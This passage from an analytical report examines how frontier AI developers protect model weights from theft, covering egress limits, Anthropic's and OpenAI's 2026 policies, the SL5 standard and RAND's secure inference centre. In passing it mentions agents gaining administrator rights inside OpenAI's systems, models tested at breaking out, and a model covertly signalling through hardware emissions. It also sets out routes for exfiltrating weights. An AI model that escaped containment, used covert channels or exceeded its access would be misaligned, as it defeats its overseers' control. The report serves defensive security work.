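These times assume that the thief uses the whole allowance and that the limit applies to all exits combined. If ten exits each had their own limit of one megabit per second, a thief who used them all could take the full model in 18.5 days. A thief could also bypass the limits through one forgotten exit, such as the management network. Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

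The limit also has to hold during an attack. An intruder who controls the equipment that enforces the limit could raise it, as could an administrator with permission to change the settings. Requiring two people to approve changes would help against a single dishonest administrator but not against a flaw in the equipment.

Compression also weakens the protection, and the leaked Mistral model performed very well even when compressed. The limit does very little to protect a LoRA file.

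Even a limit that meets all these conditions only gives the developer more time to find the intruder. At one megabit per second, a developer that took Mandiant's median of 122 days to detect espionage would find the intruder in time to stop the theft of the full model, but not of a compressed copy. For the theft of two terabytes to take 393 days, the average for the longest intrusions in Mandiant's data, the limit would have to be about 0.47 megabits per second, or 0.12 if the thief could compress the file to a quarter of its size.

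Such low limits are practical only where little data needs to leave. The service in Rinberg and colleagues' example sends out about a terabyte a day, an average of 93 megabits per second. At that rate, the whole model could be copied out in two days. A developer can therefore limit traffic from its storage and training systems much more strictly than traffic from the servers that answer customers, unless it also checks what the answers contain.

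Anthropic did not publish the rate limits it had set, so outsiders cannot work out how long a theft would take. It said that imposing the limits had forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, and that this had made it better at detecting intruders. It also thought it might eventually have to move weights to air-gapped networks.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's original policy relied on "if-then" commitments: if a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate measures.

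Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

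Anthropic's commitments on weight security can fall well short of what it recommends for the industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The next threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For these models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3 and apply to more uses.

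It recommends SL4 again for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons likely to involve such automation. Its own plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to stop them. It also plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, which should help it catch dishonest insiders, a threat the 2025 standard largely excluded.

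The industry recommendation may fall short of its aim. Anthropic wants developers to show that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely, but RAND's SL4 does not cover those states' top-priority operations. However, Anthropic also says that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers, and it would not count companies and countries that accept a credible safety regime as threats to one another's weights.

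The new policy does require Anthropic to disclose more. The company must publish reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its security goals. It calls these goals public targets, not hard commitments, and says it will grade its own progress. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed these documents but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that competitors might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

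That justification for the change is reasonable, but it does not alter what outsiders can expect. In 2025, Anthropic's policy made developing more dangerous models conditional on adequate security. By July 2026, Anthropic had made no unconditional promise to reach SL4 or SL5.

### OpenAI's requirements for GPT-6 Astra

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The latter requirement matters for weight security because an unreleased model is already worth stealing. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

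OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, gives more detail on how it protects unreleased weights. The company encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, keeps detailed logs, screens its staff and watches for unusual activity. It also runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. These measures resemble Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not say which classes of attacker they should stop. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the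 company has promised to stop a criminal gang, even if it has not promised to stop an intelligence service.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers the company says it protects against | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees without access to weights, and untargeted state attacks | Anyone without authorisation, with no classes of attacker named |
| Attackers it excludes | States that target it, about ten groups with similar resources, and insiders who have access to weights or whom a state has compromised | None named |
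| What triggers stronger protection | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, or to automate AI research | A High or Critical rating |
| Who checks | Certification bodies, hired testers and outside reviewers | Certification bodies, hired testers and internal safety bodies |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists controls that the company began to introduce, including stronger protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and more monitoring. OpenAI paused internal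 work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI gave more detail eleven days later in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Programs written by a model had to run in stronger isolation. OpenAI arranged its networks so that no single compromised workload could open a path to the internet or to other internal systems. It also removed vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. Work involving Astra had to meet the strictest requirements, and much of it stayed paused until OpenAI could move it to the new environments.

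OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of what models do when they use tools. It estimated that monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. A pause within an hour would be quick enough to interrupt the theft of a two-terabyte model even at one gigabit per second. But the system monitors models, so it might never detect an outside hacker who copied the files directly.

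On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. During its tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two dangers that the safeguards have to address: malicious users, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. It does not discuss theft of the weights. This omission matters because a thief would avoid the limits OpenAI places on customers' access to Astra's most advanced hacking skills. A model that can find previously unknown flaws is also more attractive to an intelligence service than an ordinary chatbot.

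In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, the company had not yet specified what it would do about such models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. *Path to Astra* came out two weeks later and does not mention a new version. OpenAI tightened its controls in the meantime, but it was still working out the requirements when it already had the model.

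By November OpenAI had gone further and cut entire research clusters off from the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company says the responsible approach is to train frontier models without live internet access. It regularly has its strongest models try to break out, as a test. OpenAI isolated the clusters to contain its models after the Hugging Face break-in, but the same barriers would hinder a hacker trying to send weights out. They would be less effective against a bribed employee with a drive, and servers that answer customers over the internet cannot be isolated in the same way.

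### What outsiders have checked

Both companies cite independent audits. OpenAI has SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certification, and Anthropic has both and two further certifications. For a SOC 2 Type II report, an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked as described over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an auditor checks that the company has a sound system for managing information security. These audits are useful evidence that ordinary controls exist and that staff follow them, but they do not require anyone to use a state's resources to try to steal a model.

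According to its May 2025 report, Anthropic also had third-party auditors examine the initial design of its ASL-3 controls, and they made important suggestions for improving it. The report does not include their findings, and a sound design can still fail in use. Anthropic and OpenAI both hire specialists to attack their systems, which tests the defences more directly, but outsiders can judge the results only if they are published.

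Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports once its models can automate AI research. Such a reviewer could expose weak reasoning or missing evidence, but reviewing a company's account of its security is much less demanding than attacking the systems it describes.

Anthropic's standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security. Its published figure for May 2025 was 5.2%, just within that range, and included people in "security-adjacent" roles. The figure is better evidence of how much the company was spending on security than of which attackers it could stop.

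Thiergart gave the clearest outside estimate of where companies stand in a talk that same month. She thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while others still seemed to be much lower. She thought none was protected against a state that had made it a priority target.

She presented this as her own estimate and said that companies do not publish the information. She did not describe a method or assign levels to particular companies. She is still well placed to know, because she co-leads a cross-industry task force of about 40 people that works on SL5, and she based other figures in the talk on her dealings with the companies. But her work also gives her a reason to stress how much remains to be done.

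Her estimate fits Anthropic's own account. Anthropic had just introduced ASL-3, which leaves a gap for insiders who have access to weights, and that would put it roughly where she placed most of the industry. Developers have had time to improve since then, and OpenAI has made a substantial change by isolating its research clusters. It did so after a summer in which its own agents gained administrator rights inside its research systems, so at least those systems were probably still well short of SL4 in July 2026.

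## Designs meant to withstand top-tier attackers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to protect its models against a state that makes them a priority target. Two designs from 2026 aim to provide that protection. The SL5 Standard for AI Security covers all of a company's work on its most sensitive models, including research and training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes special-purpose buildings that would be used only to run models that have already been trained.

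### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project inside a US non-profit, wrote the standard. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, said in May 2025 that the aim was to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. More than 50 people take part, including decision-makers at AI companies, national security leaders, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Their advice should make the standard more practical but does not commit their employers to adopting it.

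The task force assumes an attacker of class OC5, who might plant an employee, tamper with chips before delivery or record the radio signals that equipment gives off. It also considers attacks through data, such as training material altered to make a model misbehave. The AI itself is a possible threat too, because an advanced model might vary its hardware's radio emissions to send a secret message. Like RAND in 2024, the task force claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop such attackers.

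This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, mainly buildings, hardware and a vetted workforce. A company cannot easily put continuous shielding around a finished building or add a circuit to a chip it has already bought. The task force therefore wants companies to start now so that they can reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they need to.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. It adds guidance to 43 controls from ten families, including 11 controls on systems and communications and nine on the supply chain. A company that met all 43 would still fall short of SL5, because the complete standard will also build on the US Defense Department's rules for cloud services that handle secret information. NIST (2026) listed a talk by Thiergart on the overlay in the agenda for its workshop on AI data centre security,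 which shows interest but not endorsement.

#### What the controls require

The standard has three layers of isolation. The outermost is the "Red Zone", a physically hardened area that may span several sites. It contains a network with no connection to outside networks. The protected weights are in "weight enclaves", which are smaller isolated networks within the larger one. Only machines in an enclave can train, run or examine the model directly.

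The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. The zone has no wireless devices, and no windows unless safety rules require them. People enter through two sets of interlocking doors, which stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else, including repair staff. Racks that hold protected models also need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion.

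Hardware enforces an egress limit on each enclave, so an intruder who had taken over the software could not raise it. The task force assumes that the model is much larger than the answers that need to leave the enclave, and asks for other controls where it is not, as would probably be the case for a LoRA file. The task force has not set a rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and how long a theft should take.

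The requirements for AI chips are harder to meet. A server's main processor can ordinarily read some or all of the memory of an AI accelerator in that server. The standard requires the accelerator to block that access, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators and run only code with an approved cryptographic signature. Chip makers would have to include these features before sending a design to the factory, and the task force does not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

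Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. If a state knew of a flaw in one, the other should still protect the data. Two people must approve operations on the weights. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them so that neither can act alone.

Employees fall into five levels of sensitivity. Custodians of the weights, who are at the top level, undergo interviews and a detailed background check, which the company repeats every 13 months. But a private company cannot check job applicants against an intelligence agency's files, and the task force concedes that the government may need to help. This is a serious gap because RAND gave top-tier attackers a high chance of planting an agent.

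The standard has two other gaps. It requires companies to screen everything a model might read, but the task force acknowledges that current methods cannot reliably detect malicious content from a sophisticated attacker. It would also let a company's own security officer certify the building, and the task force has not settled whether that would give outsiders any real assurance.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

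RAND's design has a narrower purpose. Its secure inference data centre would hold trained models and answer approved users' requests while protecting the weights, the algorithms and the users' data. The design relies on partitioning (dividing the system into separate parts with few connections), one-way data links and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a component meets its specification).

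*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a conference presentation given about four months earlier, sets out a very similar plan. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young listed the steps needed to run a data centre, removed every step and feature they could do without, then worked out what each remaining part must never do. The resulting site is more like a factory with one product than a general-purpose data centre. It has custom equipment, fixed software, no ordinary networking and very few staff, and its users have to accept delays and interruptions.

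#### From request to answer

The following simplified example shows how the parts could work together when an intelligence analyst asks the model to summarise a document. RAND's own sequence may differ.

1. The request reaches an outer computer, which checks who the analyst is and converts the text to a simple, fixed format. This computer holds no weights.
2. The request crosses a one-way link into the protected area.
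3. A small checking program inside confirms the format and discards anything that does not match it.
4. The machines that hold the weights produce the summary. They can send it only to a second checking program at the exit.
5. The exit program confirms that the summary is plain text below a certain length, and adds its size to a running total of the data released.
6. The summary crosses another one-way link to an outer computer, which delivers it to the analyst.

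A one-way link, or data diode, can be an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no software flaw can make it send data back. Such links are an established way to move data between networks with different security classifications. Because the receiver cannot report that a message arrived damaged, the sender has to add extra data for repairing errors or send everything more than once.

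Two one-way links in opposite directions still form a loop, so an attacker could hide instructions in a request and receive stolen data in the answer. But the links force all data entering or leaving to take a known route, where a few simple programs can check it.

Formal methods are useful for those programs because a proof can cover every possible input, while a tester can try only a sample. Even a 100-byte message has about 10^241 possible versions. A proof could show, for example, that no input ever makes the exit program release more than 4,000 bytes in one answer. This is practical only for small programs, which is one reason to remove unnecessary features.

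A program can also be proven to meet its specification and still leak a model. If the specification limits the length of each answer but not the number of answers, the program can meet it exactly while letting the model out piece by piece. The proof also assumes that the chip carries out instructions correctly. RAND addresses this with a method that runs from the initial concept down to the circuits, so that both the hardware and the software can be simple and purpose-built.

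#### If one part fails

The design is useful against a top-tier attacker only if a single successful attack does not expose the weights. The table is derived from how the parts in the example work, not from a test.

| What the attacker has defeated | What still protects the weights | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The outer computers | They hold no weights, and the exit link carries nothing inwards | Read users' requests and answers, or send malicious requests |
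| The software that runs the model | The exit program limits the form and amount of data, and the entry link carries nothing out | Hide small pieces of the weights in believable answers |
| The exit program | The physical capacity of the exit link limits the speed of a theft | Send weights out as fast as the link allows |
| A one-way link, through tampering before installation | The checking programs and the division into parts | Open a return route that the designers did not expect |
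| An employee on site | Rules on what people may bring in or take out | Smuggle out a drive, or help to disable another protection |

The danger in the second row is the hardest to eliminate, because a centre that gives answers has to let data out. The danger depends heavily on how many answers the centre gives. If an attacker could replace every byte of each 4,000-byte answer with stolen data, leaking a two-terabyte model would take 500 million answers. A small government centre that gave 10,000 answers a day would take about 137 years to leak it, while a commercial service that gave 100 million a day would take five days. A 20-gigabyte LoRA file would leak from even the small centre in 500 days.

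### Whether such a centre can be built today

RAND writes that these centres "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Earlier assessments were less hopeful. RAND (2024) described some of the measures needed against the most capable states as not yet feasible. Nevo, who led that study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the United States was years away from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. He added that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation.

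The claim that SL5 will take years also has fewer independent sources than it seems to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that protection against the most capable states could take many years, but it cites the same RAND study.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from the word "today". RAND uses it to mean that the necessary technology exists, but still asks governments and companies to begin detailed design and prototyping. A centre whose designers started in late 2026 might open no earlier than 2028, when the SL5 Task Force's planning period begins.

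#### Running a finished model

The biggest difference is probably that RAND's centre does not train models. Users of a finished model send and receive small amounts of text, and the software can stay the same for months. Researchers training a model constantly change code, bring in large amounts of data and examine what went wrong. Each of these tasks needs a route into the system or a person with access to it.

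Nevo made the same distinction in his plan. He proposed starting with small pilot sites for inference but not for pretraining, the long first stage of training. Full-scale SL5 facilities would come later. The pilot sites could also provide emergency protection for models found after training to be critical to national security.

RAND's emergency shelter cannot protect a model whose weights have already been stolen. If the developer trained the model in an ordinary data centre, a state could have copied the weights there, or from a checkpoint that someone forgot to delete. A developer that needs protection from the first day of training must also secure its research, which is the harder problem the SL5 standard is meant to solve.

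#### New buildings and old ones

RAND's centres would be new, as would most of the buildings described in the SL5 standard. IAPS says that designing security in from the start is cheaper and sometimes necessary. RAND's optimism is therefore weak evidence about the data centres where frontier models are now. Nevo wanted the government to study whether existing sites could be converted.

This is less of a problem at lower levels of security. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. Companies could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. The SL5 standard has only a sixth as many controls, but they would take far longer to introduce because they depend on new buildings and chips.

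#### Trust in chip suppliers

The two designs may also need different things from chip makers. The SL5 standard requires accelerators with specific security features, so a company has to wait until someone makes them. A centre that controls every exit could use less trustworthy accelerators, because even if a chip had a hidden flaw, the weights would still have to pass through the checking program to leave. If RAND's design works this way, a company using it could avoid much of the wait.

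Even so, a malicious chip inside the centre could corrupt answers or hide data in them. A state could also defeat the design by tampering with the few components that guard the exits before they reached the centre. These components are simple, so they are easier to inspect and to buy from a trusted factory than the most advanced AI chips. The remaining risk is therefore smaller than that of having to trust the AI chips, but it is not eliminated.

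*AI Security Priorities* ranks areas where the field still needs work, with input from more than 20 leaders and experts. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth in importance, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. RAND's centre resembles such a module on the scale of a building, and it depends on formal verification. This is another reason for caution about the word "proven". The individual technologies may be proven, but nobody has shown publicly that they work together to protect a frontier model.

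The two positions are therefore mostly compatible. Present technology may be enough to protect a small centre that runs a finished model for a limited number of users. A frontier developer that wants the same protection while it trains, studies and sells its best models probably has to wait years.

### What the protection would cost

#### Research speed

Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave. They would have to finish a program and have it tested and signed before sending it in, which would slow down anyone who works by trying small changes and looking at the results. Studying a model's internal calculations would be particularly awkward, because it needs direct access to the weights and produces a lot of data.

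In response, the task force proposes keeping the enclaves small. Researchers could test new code quickly in confined environments outside the enclaves but still within the isolated network. A protected model could also send out a short experiment plan for a less capable model outside the enclave to carry out. Developers could save outgoing capacity by releasing only the model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning.

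This reply is less convincing for the largest training runs. Each enclave has to be at a single site, and enclaves at different sites are not allowed a direct network connection. Data too large for the egress limit has to be moved on encrypted drives. A company might therefore be unable to spread one training run over several data centres, because they would need to exchange data continuously. The task force lists this as an open problem.

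#### Customers and staff

The ban on outside connections would also prevent a developer from selling a protected model over the internet in the usual way. RAND's centre has a route for requests, but it would be a poor replacement for a public chatbot because its software is fixed and its connections are limited. If someone found a flaw in the software, the operators could not simply install a fix over the network.

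RAND accepts these limits and recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Emergency response seems an odd fit with the intermittent service in Comer and Young's plan, unless users can wait for an answer or keep a less secure backup. Comer and Young still think designers can reconcile security with users' needs if they settle the purpose first. They see "limited upside" in adding controls to a general-purpose data centre, which counts against the SL5 standard's approach of extending a general catalogue of controls. But a factory-like site suits a fixed service much better than research, so the standard's designers could fairly reply that their standard serves a different purpose.

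Under the SL5 standard, employees with greater access would have to report foreign contacts, limit second jobs and tell the company about travel. Custodians of the weights would face restrictions even after leaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that protecting a developer's know-how would also affect remote work, travel and communication. The task force has not yet decided how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, and it notes that privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely companies can monitor their staff.

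#### Money

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run US national laboratories. He does not separate the cost of security from that of the chips, power and buildings that any large data centre needs, so the added cost of security could be much smaller than the total.

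Nevo doubts that companies would pay for this on their own, because one that slowed down to improve its security could fall behind competitors that did not. He cites Google DeepMind's plan, at the time, to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties.

He answers the objection that security slows progress by proposing to develop the tools first and decide later whether to use them, since having the option would not in itself delay anyone's research. This is a good argument for funding prototypes and chip features, which are useful even if nobody builds a full-scale site. It is a weaker argument for buildings, because a company has to commit to a shielded design before construction and pay for it even if the threat turns out not to justify it.

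### What has been built or tested

There is no public evidence that anyone has built either design in full or that a state-level team has attacked one. RAND's request for detailed design and prototyping implies that its centre was still a plan in August 2026. The SL5 standard is a set of requirements, several of which depend on chips or methods that may not exist yet.

Some smaller work is under way. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a blog post by multipliercg, reports that the SL5 Task Force has been doing research and prototyping, and that a group called Intelligence Security Lab is working on highly secure clusters. The post gives no test results, and a prototype of one component would not show that a complete site could withstand an attack by a state.

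A convincing test would also need rules that do not yet exist. *AI Security Priorities* ranks specifications for top-tier attack exercises second among the most cost-effective projects. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which sells such exercises, as the paper discloses. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and insiders' credentials. A small inference pilot would be a sensible first target. The attackers would have the clear goal of getting a complete model out, and the builders could still change the design before anyone spent tens of billions of dollars on it.
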